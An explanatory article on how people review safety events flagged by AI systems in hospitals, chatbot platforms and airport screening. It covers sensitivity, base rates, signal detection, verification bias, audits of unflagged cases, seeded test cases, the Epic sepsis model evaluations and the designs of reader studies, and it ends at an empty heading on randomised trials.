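# Human review of AI-flagged safety events: missed events, alarm fatigue and trust calibration

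## What does a person reviewing AI flags do, and where are events lost?

In human review of AI-flagged safety events, software screens a stream of cases too large for anyone to read, such as vital signs on hospital wards or conversations with a chatbot. It flags those that may be an event it is meant to catch, such as a deteriorating patient, a medication error or a credible threat of violence. A person then decides which flags are real and what to do about them. Much of the research on how well this works comes from medicine and aviation, where people worked with automated alarms long before the current generation of AI.

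### From detector to action

The detector either flags a case or doesn't. A flagged case waits in a queue until a reviewer opens it, looks at the context, and confirms or dismisses it. If the reviewer confirms it, somebody still has to act, by treating the patient, correcting the prescription or calling the police.

A real event can be lost at any stage. The detector may never flag it, it may wait in the queue until it is too late to help, the reviewer may open it in time but dismiss it, or no one may act after the reviewer confirms it. Events that the detector never flagged don't appear in the review records, so an organisation that wants to count them has to search the unflagged cases.

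Some hospitals use software to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in ward patients. The software reads a patient's vital signs and laboratory results and pages a nurse when a risk score crosses a cut-off. The nurse's queue is the pager plus all the other patients, the review is a check at the bedside, and the action is a call to a doctor and a course of antibiotics. Ferrara, Bertozzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management and Patient Safety in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a review of 36 studies, that deaths from sepsis rise with each delay in antibiotic treatment. A correct flag that the nurse reaches hours later may therefore be of little use. Ferrara and colleagues also note that the detector itself can fail, because a model trained on one set of patients can perform badly on another, so they want a clinician to check its predictions.

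An incident report moves more slowly. A nurse who has noticed a wrong dose files a written account, software (where the hospital has it) sorts the report by type and severity, and a risk manager reads it and decides whether to investigate. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined how hospitals had handled harm events that the office had already found among hospitalised Medicare patients. The hospitals returned surveys on 266 events. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of these were missing from the hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems, and the inspectors could not tell whether another 16% had been captured. In 46% of the missed events, staff had not regarded the event as harm.

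That leaves 94 events that the hospitals did capture. They investigated 17 of them and made safety improvements after 11, according to OR Manager (2025), a trade publication for operating-room managers. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 to outside authorities, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they reported 5. Not every harm event calls for a formal investigation, so 17 out of 94 is not a miss rate. Reporting only 5 of the 15 is harder to excuse, since the hospitals knew of the events and had a duty to report them. People most often found the captured events by reading medical records, so these figures describe losses in a mostly human process and do not measure what AI would add or take away.

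On a chatbot platform, the reviewer works for the company. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT. Automated tools flag an account or conversation, and trained staff review it alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The route depends on the type of event. In an earlier statement, *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police.

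One case went through most of this sequence and still ended badly. In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse detection flagged a teenager's account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The company considered telling the Canadian police, decided that the case did not meet its threshold, and banned the account. The account holder is the suspect in the killing of eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. People had reviewed the flag and acted on it, but a ban does not protect anyone outside the platform. Outsiders cannot judge whether the conversations held enough evidence in June 2025 to justify calling the police, and knowing the outcome makes it easy to think they did.

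ChatGPT's version for teenagers can alert parents to signs of acute distress. The non-profit Common Sense Media found that these alerts often came late or never came when teenagers talked with the chatbot about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide, according to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*.

### A worked example

How much each kind of loss matters depends on numbers that organisations seldom publish. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but did not give the number of users or conversations behind them (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Outsiders can't tell from this figure what share of flags were real or how many events went unnoticed. An invented case with complete numbers is more useful for comparing the losses.

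Suppose a system screens 100,000 cases a year, of which 200 are real events. It flags 180 of the real events and 4,990 harmless cases.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless cases | 4,990 | 94,810 | 99,800 |
| Total | 5,170 | 94,830 | 100,000 |

The base rate, also called prevalence, is the share of all cases that are real events (200 of 100,000, or 0.2%). Sensitivity is the share of real events that the system flags (180 of 200, or 90%). Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it does not flag (94,810 of 99,800, or 95%).

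The reviewer sees only the flags, and just 180 of the 5,170 flags, or 3.5%, are real events. This share is called the positive predictive value. Spread over a year, that is about 14 flags a day, with a real event among them roughly every second day. A flagged case is still about 17 times as likely to be real as a case picked at random, but harmless cases are so common that the 5% wrongly flagged far outnumber the 90% of real events that are caught.

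The base rate drives this result. In general:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If 2% of cases were real events instead of 0.2%, the same system with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a positive predictive value of about 27%. A vendor's figure from a hospital with very sick patients is therefore a poor guide to what share of flags will be real at a hospital with healthier ones.

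Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that are harmless. Here it is 94,810 out of 94,830, or 99.98%. That is high but close to useless on its own, because a system that never flagged anything would score 99.8%.

Suppose the reviewer confirms 85% of the 180 real events the system flagged, or 153, and that action follows in time for each. Then 47 of the 200 real events are missed: 20 that the system didn't flag and 27 that the reviewer dismissed or reached too late. The combined sensitivity of system and reviewer is 76.5%, lower than the system's 90% or the reviewer's 85%, because an event must be flagged and then confirmed. It therefore matters a great deal whether a study reports the sensitivity of the system, the reviewer or the two together. Even a flawless reviewer who saw only flagged cases could catch at most 180 events.

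### Telling cases apart, and deciding how much evidence is enough

A reviewer who misses 27 events may be bad at recognising them, or may recognise them fairly well but require a lot of evidence before raising the alarm. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two explanations. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the mid-twentieth century for problems such as spotting aircraft on radar.

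Imagine that every case produces some amount of suspicion. Harmless cases mostly produce little and real events mostly produce a lot, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the average harmless case and the average real event, in standard deviations, is d' (pronounced "d-prime"), and it measures the ability to discriminate. The decision criterion is the amount of suspicion at which the person or system calls a case an event. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, then

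d' = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

where the false alarm rate is 1 minus specificity, and z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the system in the example, d' = 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9.

With d' fixed at that value, moving the criterion trades one kind of error for the other:

| Criterion | System's sensitivity | Specificity | Events flagged | False alarms | Flags that are real |
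|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 90% | 190 | 9,980 | 1.9% |
| As in the example | 90% | 95% | 180 | 4,990 | 3.5% |
| Strict | 73% | 99% | 145 | 998 | 12.7% |

The lenient setting flags ten more real events but produces 4,990 more false alarms. The strict setting removes four-fifths of the false alarms but misses 35 events that the system would otherwise have flagged. These figures are illustrative, since real scores seldom follow bell curves, but the trade-off is general. Only a larger d', from better data, a better model or a better-informed reviewer, reduces both missed events and false alarms at once.

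Much of the public argument after Tumbler Ridge was about OpenAI's threshold for a referral, which was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reported that the company defended a high threshold because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. After Canada's AI minister told the company to strengthen its safeguards, the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown predicted that it would wrongly flag more users. He argued in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026) that any such system has some threshold for separating role-play and fantasy from people who might be serious. He is right if the company changes only the threshold. If it also gets better at reading context, it could in principle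 catch more real threats without flagging more innocent people, but it has published nothing that would let anyone check.

The same distinction applies to the reviewer in the example, and the 85% figure alone doesn't capture it. Suppose one reviewer confirms 85% of the real flags and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones, about 100 cases. Another also confirms 85% of the real flags but wrongly confirms 20% of the harmless ones, about 1,000 cases. Their d' values are roughly 3.1 and 1.9, but their results would look the same in a study that reported only events caught. A reviewer's criterion can also change. Somebody who meets 28 false alarms for every real event may come to demand more evidence or look less carefully, which researchers discuss as alarm fatigue.

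### Three roles for AI in review

In the systems described so far, the AI only selects the cases that a person sees. OpenAI's automated detection of violent conversations works this way. Even a careful reviewer cannot catch an event that the AI fails to select.

AI can also order the review queue. Ferrara and colleagues found 13 studies on AI in incident reporting, most of them about sorting reports by type and severity, which helps risk managers get to the most serious ones first. They concluded that people still have to read the reports, partly because one report can involve several kinds of incident and partly because the software handles abbreviations poorly. An event with a low score stays in the queue, so ordering by itself only delays its review. But if reviewers never get to the bottom of the queue, low-scoring events go unreviewed, just as if the AI had filtered them out.

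A single tool can do both jobs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier for detecting abusive images. It gives each image a risk score that helps reviewers decide what to look at first. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that, in the company's early internal tests, reviewers would have 48% fewer images to examine for roughly the same number of abusive ones found, and flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second result follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many images raises their share by a factor of about 1.9. This would be a substantial gain in discrimination if it held up, but it comes from the developer's own tests, which covered the set of images to be reviewed and not what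 reviewers then did with them.

Finally, AI can offer a verdict for the reviewer to accept or reject. Hölzing, Rumpf and colleagues (2024), in *The Potential of Using Generative AI/NLP to Identify and Analyse Critical Incidents*, tried something close to this with 12 incident reports from German anaesthesiology. A trained anaesthesiologist and ChatGPT-3.5 each assessed every report in writing, and two experts rated all 24 assessments without knowing which were AI-written. The overall quality ratings were almost identical, at 3.17 for the human and 3.12 for the AI on a scale where 1 is best. In 11 of their 24 judgements of AI-written assessments (12 per expert), the experts thought a human had written the text, and one expert was on average 98% confident when making this mistake.

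The study by Hölzing and colleagues was small and tested an old model on cases they describe as easy. The experts rated how good the assessments looked, not whether they were correct, which is what matters to a reviewer. A wrong verdict is hard to spot when it is written in fluent, expert-sounding prose, and Hölzing and colleagues worry that experts would grow less vigilant. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) raises a related concern, that AI analysis could replace discussion among people who know the ward, and adds that there is little real-world evidence on the effects either way.

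In all three roles, the person decides how far to rely on the system. Over-reliance is accepting its output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting its output when it is right. In the worked example, a reviewer over-relies on the system by accepting one of the 4,990 false alarms as real, or by taking the lack of flags on the 20 missed events as proof that nothing is wrong. A reviewer who dismisses one of the 180 real flags under-relies on it. The same person can make all of these errors in one week, so a general instruction to trust the system more, or less, will reduce one error and worsen another. Trust has to match the system's actual reliability, a match researchers call trust calibration.

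Automation bias, one route to over-reliance, is the tendency to let automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines it through Tesla's Autopilot, incidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and air defence in the US Army and Navy, and warns that it can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Because case studies like these start from failures, they cannot show how often a nurse or content reviewer would make the same mistake.

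## How are missed events counted?

Review records can make a system look better than it is, because they leave out the events it didn't flag. In the worked example, calculating the system's sensitivity from a flawless reviewer's records would give 180 out of 180, or 100%, when the true figure is 90%. Statisticians call this verification bias. It arises whenever a test's result influences which cases get checked against the truth.

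Usually somebody checks at least a few unflagged cases, which makes the bias smaller but harder to notice. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example from cancer screening. Of 500 people scanned, 100 get an abnormal result. Biopsies on 75 of them find cancer in 50. Another 40 people have a biopsy despite a normal scan, and 5 of them have cancer. Among everyone who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

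But only one in ten people with a normal scan had a biopsy. If those 40 people are typical of all 400 with normal scans, about 50 of the 400 have cancer. Scaling up the abnormal scans in the same way turns 50 cancers out of 75 into about 67 out of 100. The scan would then have caught 67 of 117 cancers, so its sensitivity would fall to 57%, while its specificity would rise from 58% to 91%.

This correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors also chose patients with worrying symptoms, those 40 people would be more likely to have cancer than the other 360, and the correction would overstate the number missed. A few cases can also change the corrected sensitivity substantially. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, it would be 77%, and if they had found none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a human papillomavirus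 test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case among the 435 participants would have lowered that to 70%.

The precision of an estimate of missed events depends on how many missed events the checks find, so checking more cases doesn't necessarily help. In simulations of a 5,000-person screening study, Cronin and Vickers raised the share of people checked from 10% to 60% but concentrated the checks on people with high test scores. The corrected results were still very erratic because the checks found almost no missed cases.

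### Auditing unflagged cases

The most direct remedy is to have a competent person review a random sample of unflagged cases. Because the cases are chosen at random, the assumption behind the correction holds. The audit still depends on the reviewer being able to recognise an event from the record.

A simple audit is unlikely to find rare events. In the worked example, there are 20 events among 94,830 unflagged cases, so a random sample of 1,000 contains 0.2 events on average, and the auditor finds none about four times out of five.

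Finding no missed events in a random sample is weak evidence that there are none. If the true rate of events is p, the chance that n randomly chosen cases are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n cases without an event, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 1,000 cases the limit is 0.3%, or about 280 missed events among the 94,830, so the system's sensitivity could be anywhere from 39% to 100%.

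Finding one event isn't much better, because scaling it up gives an estimate of 95 missed events, nearly five times the true number. An audit that finds no missed events would have to cover about 14,000 cases to rule out more than 20. At ten minutes per case, that is well over a year's work for one person.

An auditor can search more efficiently by using a risk score to sort the unflagged cases into groups and sampling the higher-scoring groups more heavily. The auditor then weights each event found by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the auditor reads one case in ten from a group, each event found there counts as ten. For this method to work, every case must have a known, non-zero chance of selection.

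Suppose the auditor takes 500 cases from the 5,000 with the highest scores below the cut-off and 500 from the remaining 89,830. The outcome depends on where the 20 missed events are:

| Audit of 1,000 cases | Location of the 20 missed events | Chance of finding at least one | Each event found counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | Anywhere | 19% | 95 |
| Stratified | 18 in the higher-scoring group, 2 in the rest | 85% | 10 in the higher-scoring group, 180 in the rest |
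| Stratified | All in the rest | 11% | 180 |

Stratifying helps a great deal if most of the missed events scored just below the cut-off. It makes the audit less informative if they scored low, for example because the training data included no events of that kind, or because the key detail was in a note the system couldn't read. If reviewers find no missed events in the 500 low-scoring cases, there could still be about 540 in that group, so this result gives weaker assurance than the simple audit does for all unflagged cases. Nobody knows in advance which situation applies, so putting the whole audit near the cut-off would be unwise.

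### The Parkinson's chatbot audit

An audit of 100 cases can be informative when missed events are common. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) examines jAImes, a chatbot that answers the German public's questions about the disease. The events here are conversations in which the chatbot made a clinically critical error. A separate AI model rated all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days, classing 1,803 as good, 224 as partially adequate and 8 as inadequate. It also recommended 212 for human review.

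One of the researchers received 224 conversations that users had complained about and passed 45 on to two neurologists, who confirmed five as critical. Three of the five involved users with explicit suicidal thoughts, and in one of those three the chatbot offered no crisis contacts.

The neurologists then read 100 conversations drawn at random from the 1,803 rated good. Four contained critical safety issues (4%, 95% confidence interval 1.6% to 9.8%), and all four were errors about medication. In one, the chatbot inappropriately recommended memantine for Parkinson's dementia, and in another it mistook a levodopa preparation for selegiline.

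Applied to all 1,803 conversations, the 4% rate gives about 72, with an interval of about 29 to 177. Lange and colleagues warn against combining this estimate with the five found through the flags, so the two counts don't establish that the AI rater missed nearly everything. The neurologists read every conversation in the random sample but only 45 of the 224 in the other group, so the first screening may have removed some critical errors.

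The neurologists had time to read only 100 conversations, which set the sample size. Each read a different half, so how often they would have agreed is unknown. The interval assumes the conversations were independent, although several might have come from one person. The operators have since changed parts of the system. The sample contained no mishandled suicidal conversations, but by the rule of three, they could still make up as much as 3% of the 1,803 conversations, or about 54. The paper's authors include the chatbot's developer and the president of the foundation that operates it, but neither judged conversations.

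The 4% figure applies to one chatbot and one AI rater over four months. The method can be used more widely, but its success here depended on errors being common. They were nearly 200 times as common among the "good" conversations as missed events are among the unflagged cases in the worked example. An organisation looking for credible threats of violence could not rely on finding any in a sample of 100.

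### Seeded cases

An organisation can insert artificial events instead of searching for rare real ones. Airport security does this with threat image projection, in which software places a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. After the screener has raised the alarm or let the bag through, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records a hit or a miss.

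The organisation then knows how many events the reviewer should find. If it adds 100 seeded cases to the flags in the worked example and the reviewer catches 85, the reviewer's sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% interval of about 77% to 91%. Collecting 100 real events from the queue would take more than six months, and somebody would still have to identify them.

Seeded cases test different things depending on where they enter the process. Cases placed among the flags test only the reviewer and provide no information about the 20 events the system never flagged. An invented conversation or patient record fed in at the start tests the system and the reviewer together.

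Seeded cases have to be as hard to recognise as real events, and reviewers must not be able to tell them apart by other signs. Airport screeners, for example, can learn to recognise the stock test images. People base seeded cases on events they already know about, so the test can miss kinds of event the organisation has never noticed. Adding 100 seeded cases would also raise the share of event-like flags in the queue from 3.5% to 5.3%, which may change how reviewers work. Staff also need a way to withdraw a seeded threat before somebody calls the police.

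Seeding is beginning to appear in advice on AI review. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically put errors into AI output, track whether reviewers catch them and share the anonymised results with the team. The article includes no data on how well this works.

### Two independent reviewers

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Capture-recapture applies the same idea to missed events. Two reviewers search the same cases without seeing each other's results, and the overlap indicates how many events neither found:

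estimated total = (events found by A × events found by B) / events found by both

Suppose A finds 60 events, B finds 50, and 40 are the same. B finds 40 of A's 60 events, or two-thirds. If B finds two-thirds of all events, then 50 is two-thirds of the total, so the total is 75. Together, A and B find 70, so about 5 events remain undetected.

The estimate assumes that B is equally likely to find an event whether or not A found it. This is often doubtful, since a clearly documented overdose is easy for both reviewers to find and a vague deterioration is hard for both. When reviewers tend to miss the same events, their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low. An AI system trained on the past decisions of the people it works with would therefore be a poor second reviewer. The estimate can also be too high, because a harmless case that only A mistakes for an event is treated as an event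 that B missed.

The US inspector general's survey of hospitals shows how many of the harm events that inspectors found had also been captured by the hospitals. It does not show how many events the hospitals found and the inspectors did not, which this calculation also needs.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some missed events become apparent later, when the patient collapses or the user carries out the threat. An organisation can link its unflagged cases to emergency visits, deaths or police records, and so check very large numbers of cases without anyone reading them.

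*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes an American study that compared a Covid-19 self-triage tool's advice with whether patients went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Sixteen patients did, and the tool had recommended emergency care for 14 of them, a sensitivity of 87.5%. Because there were so few patients, the 95% interval is wide, from 62% to 98.5%.

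An emergency visit is also an imperfect sign of an emergency. Some people go unnecessarily, and some who should go stay at home. The tool's advice affects who goes. If it wrongly reassures someone who then stays at home, the linked records show no visit and the error counts as a correct decision. The same problem would affect a platform that looked for missed threats in arrest records, since many threats never lead to an arrest.

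Problems also arise when researchers confirm some cases with a test and others by waiting. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this differential verification and gives the example of a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the reference test, an X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on seeing no signs of a clot during follow-up. A small clot that dissolved without causing signs could count as a missed event in the first group and as a correct result in the second.

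### Epic's sepsis models

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals use. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

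Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses. That would reduce alerts but miss even more cases. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers attributed part of the gap between their results and Epic's to different definitions of sepsis onset. The researcher said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined onset using billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise.

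These results are now history for hospitals that have changed over. Epic released a second version in 2022, which a hospital can retrain on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, though more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Three evaluations from 2026 give very different impressions of how much the new model misses:

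| Evaluation of version 2 | Cut-off score | Sepsis cases missed | Flagged stays that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four US health systems, alerts live | 14 to 37 | 40% (set in advance) | 13% to 26% |
| Tufts Medicine, Boston area, alerts hidden | 25 | 38% | 14.5% |
| Mass General Brigham, alerts hidden | 9 | 18% | 11.4% |

Wong, Currey and colleagues fixed the 40% in the first row by choosing the cut-off that gave 60% sensitivity at each site, so that they could compare the other measures. Comparing it with the 67% from 2021 would therefore be a mistake. They also ran both versions on the same patients at the same sensitivity, which is a fairer comparison. The share of flagged stays with a real event was 7% to 14% with the old version and 13% to 26% with the new one. That is an improvement, though most alerts are still false.

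The 60% figure leaves out some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers followed Epic's recommendation and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At the University of Michigan, where the share was highest, the model flagged 60% of the remaining cases in advance, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there. Doctors may have recognised many of the excluded patients without help, but a hospital needs to count them if it wants to know how many septic patients get no advance warning from the model.

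In the other two evaluations, the model ran without showing clinicians its scores, so the scores could not affect which patients were counted as having sepsis. Visible alerts can affect this count because researchers commonly identify sepsis partly by looking in records for orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may be counted as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although sepsis rates at their sites did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced.

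In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the silent evaluation at Tufts, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show that results also depend on the unit of counting. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. They first counted by patient, the usual method, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay for patients who never developed it. Counted this way, 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis. When they instead checked at regular intervals whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, only 4% of alerts were correct. The second method is closer to what a nurse receiving the alerts would experience. The study is a preprint from a single health system and tested the model without local retraining, so other hospitals may get better results.

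### What counts as an event

Each of these methods requires someone to decide which cases were real. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham. Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, gave 5,832 cases. The definition used for public health surveillance gave 3,881, and the one used for federal quality reporting gave 2,366, which is 59% fewer than Sepsis-3.

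The three serve different purposes, so none is simply the correct one. But some omissions are hard to defend in a count of missed events. Wong, Currey and colleagues used a definition that requires cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out patients with sepsis who never received treatment, including those whom both the model and the doctors missed. This is verification bias again, and an audit using the same definition would not detect it.

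The count also depends on how severe an error must be to qualify as a missed event. One of the triage studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed compared an online symptom checker with nurses for 877 patients in Finland. The tool recommended less urgent care than the nurse in 151 cases, or 17%. The researchers classed 21 of these as unsafe, then examined each one and found no patient whose safety had suffered. The number of missed events is 151, 21 or 0, depending on whether an event means disagreement with a nurse, a potentially dangerous recommendation or actual harm.

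Reviewers can disagree about a case even when they share a definition. In the Parkinson's audit, the neurologists first marked five conversations in the random sample as critical, then settled on four after discussing the borderline ones. One case makes little difference there, but when events are rarer, a reviewer's errors can outnumber the real events. If an auditor in the worked example wrongly counted 1% of harmless cases as events, a sample of 1,000 would produce about ten false discoveries. Multiplying those by 95 to scale up the sample would give an estimate of nearly 950 missed events, when there are really 20. A second reader should therefore confirm every event an audit finds before the count is scaled up.

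The reporting guideline *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* (Griffey, Adler and colleagues, 2026) still treats retrospective record review as the gold standard, but notes that different approaches have produced different rates of harm. One possible reason is the time reviewers spend on each record. The Global Trigger Tool, a widely used method from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, has reviewers look for clues to harm, such as an order for an antidote, and allows them at most 20 minutes per record. The limit keeps the work affordable and the procedure consistent, but a reviewer can read the whole record of a two-day stay in that time and only part of the record of a two-month stay. Software that finds the clues faster could help reviewers find more events within the limit, and the hospital would then appear to have become more dangerous.

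## Which study designs show what AI assistance changes?

To learn how AI assistance changes the number of events reviewers miss, researchers need to compare reviews done with and without it. But a reviewer can't see the same case for the first time twice. Each study design works around this problem differently and leaves a different source of error.

### What to measure

Five outcomes belong together in any comparison, because AI can improve one of them at the expense of another.

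| Outcome | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Active review time per case | Minutes a reviewer spends working on a case, without waiting or interruptions, averaged over all cases |
| Time from flag to action | Clock time from the system's flag to the first useful step, such as a dose of antibiotics |
| Misses per real event | Real events that got no timely action, divided by all real events (or all flagged real events, if the study covers only those) |
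| False escalations | Harmless cases on which the reviewer acts, per 1,000 harmless cases reviewed |
| Right-to-wrong changes | Cases the reviewer would have judged correctly alone but misjudges after seeing the AI's output |

Average time to action leaves out the worst failures, because an event that nobody acts on has no time to action. The share of real events acted on within one hour, or within three, is a safer measure. The group without AI sees no flags from which to measure response time, but the system can run unseen and record when it would have raised them.

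Researchers also have to establish the right answers independently of the reviewers. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from review before sale. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said the true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has contributed to a wrong one. The agency was responding to the petitioner's argument that radiologists readily notice when such software gets worse.

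The FDA's main concern with triage software, which alerts clinicians to urgent scans, is time. Its *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) requires makers to show "effective triage" and gives faster review of the prioritised images as an example. *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*, written for manufacturers by the consultancy Innolitics, lists the usual measures as sensitivity, specificity and time to notification. Time to notification ends when the message is sent, so it doesn't include how long the clinician takes to open the scan or what the clinician then decides.

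The FDA rule also identifies the risk that other patients' scans will be delayed, which a study of flagged scans alone would miss. Suppose a radiologist spends six minutes on each scan, and the software moves the tenth scan in the queue to the front. That patient's result comes 54 minutes sooner and nine other patients each wait six minutes longer, so the total waiting time stays the same. The change is worthwhile if the flagged patient is having a stroke, but it makes things worse if the flag is a false alarm and one of the nine has a stroke that the software missed. A triage study should therefore report waiting times for unflagged cases too.

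### Silent running

In silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the AI scores live cases but nobody sees the output. The Tufts and Mass General Brigham evaluations of Epic's sepsis model used this design. Silent running is a cheap and safe way to check whether a system still works beyond the data its developers tested it on.

A model that performs well in development can fail on live patients. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked urine flow from infants' kidneys. In development its AUC, the chance that it scores a random event higher than a random harmless case, was 0.90. On live patients it was 0.50, no better than guessing, but clinicians did not see those predictions. The developers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91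 on two further sets of live cases.

A silent trial measures the system's sensitivity only if somebody also finds out which patients had the condition. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was wrong with the patients.

Ordinary care can also distort the results. If a nurse notices that a patient is deteriorating and treats him before he meets the definition of sepsis, a correct silent flag will look like a false alarm.

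The main limitation of shadow mode is that reviewers do not see the AI's output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* points out that the hidden outputs could not cause automation bias when an NHS team ran chest X-ray software this way. For the same reason, the team could not measure that bias. Shadow mode can still be used to estimate the maximum benefit of live flags. If staff had already started treating 150 of 180 flagged patients by the time the hidden flag appeared, a live flag could have brought treatment forward for at most 30.

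### Reader studies and crossovers

In a multi-reader multi-case study, several reviewers judge the same set of cases with and without AI, and their judgements are compared with known answers. Because reviewers differ in skill and cases differ in difficulty, the study needs many of both for its results to generalise well to other reviewers and cases. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends how to run such studies for software that marks suspicious areas on scans. In its summary of that guidance, the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) emphasises that researchers should choose their hypotheses, outcomes and statistical methods in advance.

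In the quickest version, the reviewer answers, sees the AI's output and answers again. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca, 2026) used this design with 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. Each doctor looked at 20 chest X-rays, half of them showing a collapsed lung, and then saw the same images with the AI's annotations.

When doctors give an answer before seeing the AI's output and can then revise it, the study shows which individual decisions changed. But the doctors also get a second look at the image, and might have spotted the problem then without any help. Committing to an answer first may also make them more independent than they would be in ordinary work, where the AI's annotation is often on the screen from the start.

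The study by Cırıl and colleagues also shows how much the choice of questions matters. Before the AI appeared, they asked whether the doctor saw a collapsed lung. Afterwards, they asked whether the doctor would order a CT scan. They coded everyone who had answered "yes" to the first question as not intending to order a scan, so a doctor who had already meant to order one counts as having changed course. They acknowledge that the two questions don't match. Their measure of "captured" cases can only go up, because it counts a case if the doctor was right at first or ordered a scan after seeing the AI. Because every AI output in the study was correct, the doctors had no opportunity to follow wrong advice.

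In a crossover study, each reviewer judges every case once with AI and once without. A washout period between the two readings, often about four weeks, gives reviewers time to forget the cases. Half the reviewers start with AI and half without, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

Memory remains a source of error, since reviewers may remember an unusual case for much longer than a month. Learning is another, because a reviewer who starts with AI may learn from it where to look and then do better in the session without it. A longer gap between sessions won't undo that. Reviewers also contradict themselves when they reread cases, with or without AI, so some of the right-to-wrong changes in a crossover are just inconsistency. Researchers can estimate how many by having reviewers read some cases twice without AI.

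### Randomised trials

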